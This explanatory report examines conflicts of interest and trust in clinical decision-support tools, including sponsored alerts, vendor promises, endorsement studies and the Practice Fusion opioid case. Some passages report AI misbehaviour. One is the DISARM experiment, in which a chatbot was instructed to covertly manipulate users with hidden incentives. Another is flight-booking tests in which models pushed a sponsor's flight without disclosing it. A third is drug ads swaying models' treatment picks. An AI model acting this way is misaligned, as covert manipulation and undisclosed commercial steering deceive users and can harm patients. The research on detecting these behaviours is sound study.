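In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict of interest when it would stay hidden and 16% when they had to disclose it. Optional disclosure worked about as well, with 23% accepting, but the researchers told people whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Without that notice, probably few people would think about a missing disclosure.

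These results suggest that the main benefit of disclosing an alert's funding may come before any doctor sees the alert. A vendor that knows it will have to name the drug company on the screen may turn the money down. Sah adds that this works best when advisers know about the duty to disclose when they accept the conflict of interest. A rule that applied only to contracts already signed would lose much of this effect.

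Loewenstein and colleagues found that advice from a second person without a conflict of interest also helped listeners, who then put less weight on the biased advice. But this worked only if both pieces of advice arrived together, each came with an honest description of the adviser's incentives, and the biased advice was clearly biased. A hospital could do something similar by showing an independent guideline next to a sponsored alert, though an alert with only a small slant towards one brand would not meet the last condition.

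Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of laboratory experiments in which disclosure helps listeners, because they argue it works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This criticism applies less to the dot experiments, where the benefit came from advisers avoiding the conflict of interest, but it is a serious problem for experiments in which an AI manipulates everyone it talks to.

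### Exposing a hidden aim during the conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface called DISARM that exposes an assistant's manipulation during the conversation. In their experiment, 488 Americans chose a topic and asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to secretly push people towards a harmful belief. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

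A control group of 250 people used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the other 238 saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. They also saw labels on replies that used a manipulative tactic, and could click on a reply to see the suspect phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. A summary gave a running count across the conversation.

People rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after talking to the chatbot. The control group moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position, and the DISARM group moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The DISARM group also thought worse of the chatbot. The table shows some of these differences, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

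| Rating after the conversation | Difference with DISARM |
|---|---|
| The assistant is ethical | −0.85 |
| I trust that it had good intentions | −0.84 |
| It is reliable | −0.78 |
| It is capable | −0.52 |
| I plan to act on at least some of the advice | −0.52 |

In the DISARM study, people's view of the chatbot's intentions fell more than their plans to follow its advice, which fits the result for the chatbot described as manipulative in Pataranutaporn's experiment. Both results suggest that a survey of perceived motives will overstate how much a disclosure changes reliance. The DISARM study measured reliance only as a stated intention, because nobody had to act on the advice.

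DISARM revealed tactics and incentives together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of knowing the motive. Perhaps most of the benefit came from seeing a highlighted phrase and an explanation of how it influences the reader. Separating the effects would require one group that saw only the incentives and another that saw only the tactics. The "Sponsored" label in the e-book study revealed a motive without pointing to any particular argument, and its effect on choices was small and uncertain.

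Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, which is the situation that worries Cain and Banker. DISARM labeled individual replies, so it gave people more specific information than a general warning would, but the experiment didn't test whether they remained open to good advice.

DISARM could determine what to flag because the chatbot planned its tactic and incentive before each reply, and the interface had access to that plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. A hospital therefore couldn't yet add such a system to an assistant without help from the vendor, which might have something to hide.

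Users with DISARM confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. They disputed the content of its advice in 28% and went along with it in about 40%. Disputing the content may be better for a doctor, since she can check a claim about kidney function more easily than a vendor's intentions.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have made different promises about advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the assistant's answers, prevent them from influencing those answers, and keep conversations private from advertisers. The next month, Anthropic announced that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It added that it would explain its reasons if it ever revisited this decision.

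Each company also publishes a document on how its models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider harm that its conduct could do to the company, but otherwise give the company's interests no special weight when advising people. Both documents let other businesses customise the models within limits.

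This last provision matters because users often meet a model through another company's product. In the flight-booking experiments, for example, models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes recommended a sponsor's expensive flight when the booking site's instructions favoured it, and usually failed to disclose the sponsorship. A doctor therefore learns little from a promise about ads in ChatGPT or Claude about a hospital's assistant that runs on the same model. The doctor would need to know what the hospital's supplier has promised and how it has instructed the model.

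The promises also differ in how easily a user can check them. Anyone who sees an ad in Claude will know that Anthropic has changed its policy, but nobody can tell from a single answer by either company's assistant whether advertisers have influenced it.

Anthropic's policy means giving up advertising revenue, so it is more than a statement of good intent. But a company that earns its money mainly from businesses and subscribers gives up less than one with a vast number of free users, and having no ads is also a selling point. Subscriptions create motives too, since a vendor that depends on them wants its customers to keep paying.

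### When a promise is evidence

The case for ignoring most promises comes from signalling theory, which biologists and economists use to explain why some signals are believable. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, summarise one version, in which honest signals are those that are costly to produce or difficult to manipulate. The argument about vendors runs as follows:

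1. A promise is evidence of honesty only if honest vendors are more likely to make it than dishonest ones.
2. Every vendor would like users to trust it, so every vendor wants to make the promise.
3. A dishonest vendor will hold back only if it expects to lose more from breaking the promise than it gains.
4. It expects to lose something only if somebody might catch it and make it pay.

Suppose a vendor can earn $10 million by steering recommendations while promising not to, but would face $100 million in fines and lost business if caught. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected loss is $5 million, so the false promise is profitable. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $20 million, more than the vendor would earn.

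The doctor can work out how much the promise should change her trust in the vendor. Suppose she thinks half of all vendors steer. If every vendor makes the promise, she learns nothing from it. If the risk of exposure stops four in five of the steering vendors from making it, while every honest vendor does, the chance that a vendor who promises is steering falls to 17%. In the earlier drug example, a recommendation from that vendor would leave her 61% sure the drug was right, compared with 43% without the promise.

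One objection is that people often keep promises they could break without penalty. The advisers who turned down a conflict of interest for ethical reasons, and earned less as a result, show that money isn't the only motive. Some vendors surely have staff like them. But the doctor can't tell who they are, and a company's managers and finances can change while its promise stays on the website.

A better objection is that publishing a promise makes it riskier to break, because journalists, customers and courts can quote it against the vendor. Even a promise that was free to make can therefore bring a penalty later. This is consistent with the argument, which concerns the penalty for breaking a promise, but it makes the wording matter a great deal. "We put patients first" is too vague for anyone to prove a breach, whereas an employee, an auditor or a bank record could show that "No drug company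 has paid for any part of this alert" is false.

Penalties may also work less well in practice than in the arithmetic. Loewenstein and colleagues cite experiments in which disclosure worked better when listeners could punish biased advisers or had many rounds of feedback. They doubt that either remedy is practical where bias is hard to identify, and it is hard to identify in a choice between two similar anticoagulants. Outside researchers can test a model with invented sponsors, but detecting the influence of a vendor's real sponsors would usually require access to its instructions and contracts.

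A vendor's promise of good intent could do harm even if it is uninformative. In Pataranutaporn's experiment, describing the GPT-3 chatbot as caring raised people's opinion of it and its advice, and a vendor's promise might have the same effect. The doctor would then be less careful with the recommendations that most need scrutiny.

### US rules on naming the developer and the funder

From January 2025, a US rule known as HTI-1 required federally certified patient-record software to let users look up facts about the decision-support tools that its maker supplied, including who had developed each tool and who had funded its technical development. Software makers seek certification because hospitals and doctors need certified products to take full part in some Medicare programmes.

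In December 2025, as part of a wider plan to reduce regulation, the US health department proposed removing the rule's requirements for these fact sheets about AI tools, which it calls "model cards." The proposal does not change the law unless the department issues a final rule, but a vendor deciding whether to accept a sponsor's money could no longer be sure it would have to name that sponsor.

Even as written, the rule had gaps. It covered funding for a tool's technical development, so a drug company that paid a yearly marketing fee might not appear. Software makers did not have to supply this information for tools that a hospital bought elsewhere and added itself. The information only had to be available to users who looked for it, which few people may do. Sah cites a study in which only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a public website listing industry payments.

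A doctor with four minutes left in an appointment is unlikely to open a fact sheet about an alert. A hospital committee choosing software has more time and could refuse to license a tool whose sponsor sells the drug it recommends. The dot experiments suggest that the rule might also have made some vendors reluctant to take money they would have to declare.

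## Trust in the institutions that build, endorse or regulate a tool

Institutional trust is trust in the organisations that build, endorse, deploy or regulate a system. A doctor who never opens an alert's fact sheet probably still knows that her hospital approved the alert, and she may have heard that a university developed the model or that a regulator certified it. In the first weeks, before she has seen the alert get many cases right or wrong, her trust in these institutions is often all she can use to judge it.

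### Four institutions behind one alert

Four kinds of institution might give a doctor a reason to trust the anticoagulant alert, and each leaves something open.

| Institution | What the doctor may know | What she may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A university built the model | Whether anyone tested it outside that university's own hospital |
| User organisation | Her hospital approved the alert | Whether the committee ran tests or just read the vendor's brochure |
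| Professional body | A society of heart specialists recommends it | Whether the society looked at patients with poor kidney function |
| Regulator | It has a safety certificate | Whether the certificate covers the choice of brand as well as the dose |

Knowing what kind of organization developed a tool helps a doctor guess the developer's motives, and so the tool's purpose, but it doesn't mean that anyone has checked the tool. Approval by a hospital, a professional body or a regulator implies that someone has, though some check much more thoroughly than others.

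Lay people also wonder who runs AI programs. In interviews for *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care*, a person caring for someone with dementia asked whether such programs were run by Meta, by "a reputable company" or by "some Joe Schmo sitting in his basement".

### When approval is a good reason to trust a tool

For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals. A senior cancer nurse told them she would trust an AI tool if her hospital vouched for it. "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm," she explained.

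This is how trust in an institution passes to a tool. The nurse trusts the hospital, the hospital vouches for the tool, and so she trusts the tool. Her reasoning is sound if three things are true:

- The hospital tested this tool, and not just an earlier product from the same vendor.
- It tested the tool for this use, on patients like hers.
- It would bear a cost if the tool turned out to be wrong.

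A hospital committee's approval should raise a doctor's confidence in an alert much more if the committee has tested the alert itself. Suppose a doctor thinks an alert has a 60% chance of being good enough to use. If the committee runs its own tests, and approves 90% of good alerts and 20% of bad ones, its approval should raise her estimate to 87%. If the committee only reads the brochure, and approves 95% of good alerts and 85% of bad ones, its approval should raise her estimate only to 63%, even though she would see the same notice of approval.

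The Jordanian interviewees gave good reasons to insist on tests for the particular use. A cardiologist wanted proof that a tool worked "in our patients and in our hospital". An infectious-disease specialist pointed out that bacteria in Jordan resist different antibiotics from those in the United States, so a tool trained on American prescriptions could recommend the wrong drug. A pharmacist described patients who take herbal remedies without telling their doctors, which a tool cannot account for if it doesn't collect that information. Even thorough testing by an American regulator could miss these problems.

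An institution that stands to lose from a tool's errors has a reason to test it properly. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, an article on clinical reasoning, frames this in terms of commitments, arguing that people owe trust to parties who can answer for breaking them. A hospital can answer for approving a tool, but it is often unclear whether it would have to. A psychiatrist in the Jordanian study asked whether the hospital or the software company would be liable if he followed a wrong recommendation, and said that Jordanian law did not settle the question. If the doctor alone takes the blame, the hospital loses less by approving a poor tool, so its approval is weaker evidence that the tool is good.

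In these interviews, people described what they think they need to trust AI. Some of the 22 interviewees had used AI tools or similar software, while others were imagining tools they might use one day. The researchers didn't observe anyone making a decision with an AI tool.

### What clinicians and patients prefer

Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists with AI experience at two hospitals, one in Amsterdam and one in Zurich. Sixteen said that the institution behind a tool affects their trust in it. They tended to prefer large universities, university hospitals and non-commercial research bodies to private companies. Endorsement by a major radiological society, European certification, and adoption by reputable hospitals also increased their trust.

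Adoption by other hospitals is good evidence only if those hospitals did their own tests. In the example above, approval by one careful committee raised the doctor's estimate to 87%. Her estimate should rise to 97% if a second hospital ran equally good tests of its own and also approved the alert, but stay at 87% if the second hospital just copied the first.

Two of the 18 radiologists said that a respected institution might persuade them to try a tool, but that accuracy and reliability would decide whether they adopted it. The others may largely agree, since 17 of the 18 named accuracy and reliability as important to their trust, and most ranked them first.

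The interview guide also covered developers' reputations, so 16 is the number of radiologists who think reputation matters when the subject comes up. It might not come up often otherwise. Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, reviewed 27 studies and sorted what affects health workers' trust into eight themes, including transparency, usability and clinical reliability. The developer's identity was not one of them, perhaps because few researchers had asked about it. The radiologists also worked at university hospitals, so they were partly expressing a preference for institutions like their own.

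The preference for public institutions was much stronger in a Norwegian survey about AI in clinical neurophysiology, the specialty that tests nerves, muscles and brain activity. *Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026) asked 64 hospital staff and 129 patients which organisations they trusted to store and use their health data securely, lawfully and ethically when training AI.

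| Organisation | Staff who trust it | Patients who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Public healthcare providers | 78% | 86% |
| Universities and research bodies | 71% | 72% |
| Private healthcare providers | 31% | 23% |
| Industry or commercial suppliers | 8% | 11% |

These gaps are large, but the question was about handling data. A patient might expect a company to be careless with her records and still think it makes an excellent nerve test. The sample is also weak, because only 11% of the patients who received the questionnaire answered it, and Norwegians have unusually high trust in their public institutions.

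Dunker and colleagues point out that academic researchers can build a working model but usually lack the time, money and regulatory expertise to turn it into a certified medical device, so a company generally has to be involved. A doctor who hears that an alert "came from a university" may therefore be using a product that a university developed and a company sells. In that case, the doctor can infer little from the university's role about who chose the default brand or took a sponsor's money.

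Kuo, Freethy and colleagues (2024) found similar preferences in a much larger body of interviews. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* combined 44 studies of what patients, clinicians, researchers and health-service leaders think of AI that diagnoses disease. The studies included 689 interviewees and 402 focus group participants. Five patients and members of the public helped carry out the synthesis.

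Patients and clinicians in several of these studies distrusted AI from companies because they thought companies might lie about or exaggerate their results. Many preferred tools from clinicians or research institutions. For some, either regulation or evidence that the public shared in the benefits would be enough to overcome their distrust. Clinicians also expected professional bodies to set rules for using AI, and felt they needed such rules before they could trust individual products.

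In 31 of the 44 studies, however, people were discussing AI that was hypothetical for them. It is easier to reject a company's tool in a discussion than when the tool is on the screen and more patients are arriving in the waiting room.

### Behaviour that only looks like trust

Kuo and colleagues also report a distinction from one of the 44 studies between trust and "trust-like" behaviour. In *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, Hallowell and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people, mostly specialists in genetics and computing, about software that helps diagnose rare diseases from photographs of faces.

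One interviewee had little faith in big technology companies but had noticed that distrust doesn't stop people from using their products. "If I fundamentally distrusted Facebook I would have cancelled my account, and I haven't," the interviewee said. Hallowell and colleagues conclude that people may act as if they trust a provider because they depend on its service and have no reasonable alternative.

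This makes records of use hard to interpret. If every doctor in a hospital uses a company's alert, they may trust the company, or they may have nothing else to use. It also means the low figures for companies in the Norwegian survey don't predict how often Norwegian doctors would follow a company's tool once their hospital had installed it.

Hallowell's interviewees expected patients to trust an algorithm more if their own doctor used it. Patients' trust in the tool would then depend on trusting their doctor to have judged it well. The interviewees were guessing about patients, whom the researchers didn't interview.

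Distrust of a company can also spread to the people who work with it. One interviewee avoided working with companies because patients' families, once told of the connection, might wonder whose interests the advice served. If a hospital puts a distrusted company's name on a screen, patients may therefore lose some trust in its doctors as well as in the tool.

### Confidence in companies, universities and governments

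The studies so far come mostly from rich countries, and attitudes elsewhere differ. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, which Gillespie and colleagues at Melbourne Business School ran between November 2024 and January 2025. KPMG, a consultancy that advises businesses on adopting AI, paid for part of the survey. The table shows how many people had high confidence in each kind of institution to develop and use AI in the public's best interests.

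| Institution | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 58% | 50% |
| Healthcare institutions | 47% | 41% |
| Big technology companies | 55% | 30% |
| Commercial organisations | 39% | 23% |
| Government | 39% | 26% |

In advanced economies, trust in universities is 20 points higher than trust in big technology companies. In emerging economies the gap is only three points, and people trust big technology companies more than healthcare institutions. The Dutch, Swiss and Norwegian results may therefore be a poor guide to how a doctor in India or Nigeria would react to a company's name.

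People trusted governments no more than companies in general, but they were rating governments as developers and users of AI, not as regulators. The ratings may therefore not reflect how much users value a regulator's approval. Someone who wouldn't want a ministry to build a diagnostic tool might still be glad that an agency had inspected one.

The researchers also statistically modeled what predicts trust in AI. Their institutional factor combined confidence in these institutions with the belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks. KPMG's report calls institutional factors the strongest "drivers" of trust.

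The survey can't show that improving a person's view of an institution would make her trust AI more, because each person answered all the questions in one sitting, and someone who is generally enthusiastic about AI will probably express confidence in the laws, the companies and the technology alike. Confidence in institutions was also more weakly correlated with using AI (0.40) than with trusting it (0.54), so it accounts for about 16% of the variation in use and 29% of the variation in trust. The survey measured use by how often people said they used AI, not by whether they followed its advice.

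### Experiments that vary the company

An experiment can separate cause from general enthusiasm by randomly varying what people learn about a company. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) did this with 600 people in Singapore in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*. Participants read short descriptions of unnamed AI companies and rated how much they trusted each one. The descriptions combined five traits, each with a good, middling and poor version. Each participant rated 27 companies that counted towards the results.

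A company with the poor version of every trait scored about 2.9. Fully explaining how its technology works, instead of not explaining it at all, added 1.8 points. Having a vision of the technology's benefits for society and listening to customers, instead of doing neither, added 1.5. Following international industry standards instead of the company's own added 0.6, and following national standards added 0.5. Technology that could handle many complex environments, instead of only standard ones, added just 0.1.

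Prissé and colleagues conclude that technical performance hardly matters to people because they assume AI will work well enough for their needs. The company descriptions don't really test this, because even the least capable company had technology that did its job in standard conditions, and no description mentioned errors. Saying that a tool got 10% of doses wrong would surely have lowered its rating by more than a tenth of a point.

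The result for benevolence is more troubling, because almost any company, honest or not, could say that it envisions benefits for society and listens to customers. Participants rewarded such claims more than twice as much as compliance with international standards, which outsiders can check. They rewarded full explanations most, although the descriptions did not suggest that participants would see or understand those explanations.

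The experiment is good evidence that such descriptions change people's opinion of a company, because the researchers controlled who read what. But participants received no advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better opinion would lead people to follow a company's AI more.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, came closer to measuring that. They had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds, either about government surveillance or about whether social media makes people stupid. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that the chatbot was DiscoveryAI, from a new American company. The others read that it was ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese company. Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, instructed to argue against the person's opinion.

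Before the debate, people who expected a Chinese chatbot had less "human-like" trust in it, meaning trust in its benevolence, integrity and intentions. Their trust in its competence and usefulness was no lower. The Chinese label made no detectable difference to how far the chatbot changed their minds, or to how often they conceded a point or argued back. Further statistical tests largely supported the conclusion that the label had little or no effect, rather than an effect the experiment was too small to detect.

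Inattention can't easily explain this, because Liu and colleagues excluded the 40 people who failed to recall what they had read earlier in the experiment. Similarly, in the studies of the security robots and of the chatbot that researchers described as manipulative, information about intentions changed people's opinion of a machine more than it changed their response to it. The result from Liu and colleagues is also a reason for caution about stated preferences for local products. In the Norwegian survey, about half of both staff and patients said they would trust an AI system more if it came from Norway or elsewhere in Europe, compared with 9% for the rest of the world.

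Debating social media differs from prescribing drugs in ways that could matter a lot. People can judge an argument about social media for themselves, whoever makes it, but a doctor often can't check why an alert prefers one brand. Nobody in the debates stood to lose anything by changing their mind. Both companies were new and fictitious, so neither had a reputation, and a famous hospital's name might have a stronger effect than a country's.

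### Whether a respected name causes over-reliance

A respected institution's name might make people careless. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* describes a possible explanation from Ferrario and colleagues, who hold that trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while monitoring less closely what makes it reliable. If a hospital's approval leads a doctor to stop comparing the tool's doses with laboratory results, she will miss errors that she would have caught in a tool from an unknown company.

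The Jordanian interviews suggest that junior doctors might be most at risk. A doctor in his second year of practice found it reassuring to think of AI as a "silent supervisor". A surgeon worried that junior doctors might not feel able to question a confident answer from AI, and 17 of the 22 professionals raised similar concerns about confident errors. An answer that the hospital had officially endorsed would presumably be even harder to question, though the researchers didn't test this.

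Other evidence suggests that people can trust an institution and still question what it gives them. Birdwatchers who admired the Cornell Lab still checked its app's identifications. Dunker and colleagues described a case in which a nurse, using AI that is as accurate as a physician, decides that a patient with suspected carpal tunnel syndrome doesn't need to see a specialist. Roughly a fifth of the 22 physicians surveyed would not have trusted the decision as much as their own, and another fifth were unsure, even though most staff had confidence in the public health service. These physicians may have been objecting to the nurse's new role as much as to the software.

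The best evidence from real work comes from Lebovitz and others (2022), whose study is included in Kuo and colleagues' synthesis. They spent more than 500 hours observing radiologists in three departments that used diagnostic AI. All the tools were highly accurate, but only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer engaged with theirs. Others complained about having to check results they ended up dismissing, and one said that evaluating them wasn't worth the time. Having an approved tool in the department was evidently not enough to make these doctors rely on it, let alone over-rely on it. But all three departments had adopted AI, so the study can't show whether the radiologists would have relied on the tools even less without their employer's backing.

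None of these studies tests the claim directly. To do that, researchers would have to run the earlier hypothetical vendor-label experiment on real doctors, using institutions' names as the labels. Liu and colleagues randomised the institution's name, but their chatbot always argued against the participant, even when the participant was right.

Even if such an experiment found that a respected name increased over-reliance, the name might still do more good than harm. A famous hospital's name might have the opposite effect to vendor label B, making doctors follow more of a tool's outputs, whether right or wrong. They would then make more correct decisions with a tool that was usually right, and fewer with one that was usually wrong. The effect on patients would therefore depend mainly on whether the hospital endorsed only good tools.

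A hospital that had actually tested the tool could give the doctor its findings as well as its endorsement. It might write, for example, that the doses were reliable in adults with normal kidney function but often too high in patients over 80. She could then accept most alerts quickly and spend her four minutes on those the hospital's tests had shown to be doubtful.

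## Drug-company money in clinical decision support

The sponsored anticoagulant alert is hypothetical, but doctors have used software with similar funding. Practice Fusion, a patient-record software vendor, let an opioid maker pay for an alert and help design it. OpenEvidence, an AI chatbot that most US doctors now use, sells advertising to drug companies, but there is no good evidence that its advertisers influence its answers.

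### How an opioid maker bought an alert

The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) describes the deal between Practice Fusion and a drug company it calls "Pharma Co. X". Practice Fusion accepted the account as true in an agreement that deferred its prosecution. It generally gave its software to doctors for free and earned some of its money from drug companies that paid for alerts.

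The two companies began talking in autumn 2013. They considered a tool to help doctors screen patients for opioid abuse risk, but didn't pursue it. In April 2014, an internal email warned a Practice Fusion salesperson about the legal implications of saying that the drug company had influenced clinical decisions with sponsorship money. The email contrasted this with a marketing programme, where a banner could influence prescribing.

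By March 2015, the drug company was worried that public alarm about opioids was leading doctors to prescribe lower doses. Practice Fusion proposed an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and patients taking immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous than the drug company's extended-release products but also less profitable for it. Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring the drug company 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. They left these figures out of the written proposal and planned to explain them in person. They included a research study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

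Under a contract that took effect in March 2016, the drug company agreed to pay $959,700, of which $815,100 was for work on the alert and $144,600 was for an analysis of past data. The contract included assurances that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage doctors to prescribe the company's own products, although both sides expected the project to increase sales of those products. A hospital that had asked to see the contract would have learned who the sponsor was, but would also have been falsely reassured about the alert's purpose.

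The drug company's marketers helped with the design. In January 2016, its director of electronic marketing asked for a checkbox for doctors to record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. Practice Fusion's next draft listed these opioids as a treatment option. Its chief medical officer approved the change, despite having no experience treating pain or prescribing extended-release opioids.

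### What doctors could see

The alert went live in July 2016 and had three parts. The first encouraged doctors to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire for patients who had a chronic pain diagnosis or at least two recent scores of 4 or more. The third prompted the doctor to make a follow-up plan and offered a drop-down menu.

The menu listed nine options alphabetically, including surgery, physical therapy and ordinary painkillers. One was "opioid therapy", with extended-release drugs mentioned in brackets. The menu contained no brand names, no false claims and no recommendation of one option over another. But medical guidance did not recommend these options equally, and staff at both companies had read that guidance while designing the alert.

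| Guidance | What the alert did |
|---|---|
| Prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain (Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or CDC) | Listed opioids on an equal footing with other treatments |
| Start with immediate-release opioids (CDC) | Offered extended-release opioids for patients who had never taken an opioid |
| Reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain (CDC) | Offered them for milder pain, and for some patients with separate short-term complaints |
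| Screen patients for drug misuse and take other precautions (a medical journal article) | Used the article's list of treatments, added opioids and left out the precautions |

A doctor who knew the guidelines could have noticed the problem without knowing about the funding. But she could not see that marketers had asked for the opioid entry, or that the vendor had calculated what it was worth. The companies planned the messages as "unbranded", and the Justice Department's account mentions no notice telling doctors who had paid. Without such a notice, doctors lacked the additional reason for skepticism that a known motive provides.

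The alert was also a simple set of rules rather than AI that learns from data. It compared pain scores with a threshold and opened a fixed menu. That made the slant fairly easy to prove afterwards, because investigators could compare the menu with the guidelines and find the emails that had shaped it. If a language model favoured a sponsor's drug, investigators might have no fixed menu to examine.

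### What the alert did to prescribing

By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients to 97,000 healthcare providers. It stayed live until spring 2019 and fired more than 230 million times, or about seven million times a month. Many of those alerts probably only encouraged doctors to record a pain score.

Its effect on prescribing is much less clear. Practice Fusion told the drug company in December 2016 that doctors were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids, especially in emergency medicine, orthopaedics and pain medicine. The Justice Department also says that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't, but gives no figures for the difference.

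That comparison can't show how much of the difference the alert caused. The alert fired for patients in pain, so doctors who treated many such patients would have seen it more often and probably prescribed more opioids anyway. Practice Fusion also had a commercial reason to tell its client that the alert was working. To measure the effect, it would have had to switch the alert off for a random selection of practices.

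At the same meeting, Practice Fusion reported that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. Doctors may give these drugs to the patients who are hardest to treat, so this doesn't prove that the drugs work worse. One of the drug company's lawyers had doubts about the alert and considered pausing it. The documents that Practice Fusion then sent for legal review did not explain the commercial aim, and the alert ran for more than two more years.

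In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. According to the law firm Covington, only $26 million of this was for the criminal case over the opioid deal. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, including allegations that Practice Fusion had obtained government certification for its software under false pretences and had made deals with 13 other drug companies to promote their products through alerts. The criminal part alone was about 27 times what the opioid maker had agreed to pay for the deal. A vendor that expected such a penalty if caught, and cared only about money, would accept the deal only if it thought the chance of being caught was below 4%.

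### A chatbot paid for by advertising

OpenEvidence answers doctors' medical questions with a summary and links to the research behind it. It launched in 2024 and, like Practice Fusion's software, is free for doctors. About 65% of US doctors used it in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters, according to an NBC News report that Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* summarises.

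Other estimates are lower. The Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?*, reprinted from The New York Times in June 2026, reports that more than half of US doctors use OpenEvidence regularly. The article also cites a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, nearly three times the share who used ChatGPT. These figures come from different dates and probably count different things, since a doctor who tried the app once in April may not be a regular user.

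OpenEvidence's revenue comes from advertising, often for drugs and medical devices. Doctors see the ads during the roughly five seconds they wait for an answer. The company says that ads appear on 5% of questions, which would be about 1.5 million of the 30 million questions it reported for May 2026.

The ads are therefore much more like the banner in the 2014 email than the opioid alert that Practice Fusion built. Buying five seconds of a doctor's attention does not give an advertiser any control over the answer that follows. There is also little evidence of commercial steering in health chatbots more generally. The review *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* found only two relevant studies of consumer chatbots, and neither showed systematic steering.

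Even if advertisers have no influence over the answers, an ad can still influence the doctor directly. She might read a drug's name while she waits for an answer, then see the same drug listed among three acceptable choices. Drug companies presumably buy the ads because they expect more prescriptions, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### How accurate OpenEvidence is

The New York Times reports that studies of OpenEvidence, including one from the Mayo Clinic, found its answers generally accurate and based on evidence, though not flawless.

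*User Beware*, a case series, tested a problem close to that of the doctor choosing an anticoagulant dose. Several users asked six AI tools to recommend doses for patients with kidney impairment. OpenEvidence's doses agreed with the research literature 94.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% each for Copilot, Claude and Perplexity, 50% for ChatGPT and 27.9% for Gemini. OpenEvidence's doses agreed less often with the drug reference Lexicomp, 72.3% of the time. When users repeated the same prompt, its recommended daily dose varied by 50% on average. That was the smallest variation of the six, but it could matter a great deal to a patient whose kidneys clear a drug slowly.

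Comparisons with the newest general models are more contested, as Spichak explains in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, compared OpenEvidence and a rival medical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A panel of AI models graded the answers to 500 questions from two standard benchmarks. Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have learned the benchmark answers in training, so the team added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians rated each answer without knowing which tool had produced it. The general models did better on all three sets of results.

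OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It criticised the methods and said the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and the company had refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests.

A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models. None of its authors works for OpenEvidence, but the company helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. The preprint appears to be *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), which also reports separate results for physicians who were registered OpenEvidence users and those who weren't. This is a sensible precaution because users might prefer a style they already know.

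Anyone comparing the two studies therefore has to consider the evaluators' motives as well as the vendor's. Hiding the tools' names from the physicians helps, but it doesn't prevent bias in the choice of questions. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

### An ad in front of the question

Accuracy tests could also miss an advertiser's influence. Mahmud Omar and colleagues showed why in an experiment on drug ads and general-purpose AI models, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. Shryock (2026) gives the main results in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, and Jeannot (2026) adds figures for individual models in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*.

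The researchers tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in the versions available in February 2026, on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. In the main experiment, a model had to choose one of four drugs for a patient. It received either the case alone or the case immediately preceded by a real drug ad, clearly labelled as paid. The ad described the product but contained no request to recommend it. Everything else stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the choices was due to the ad.

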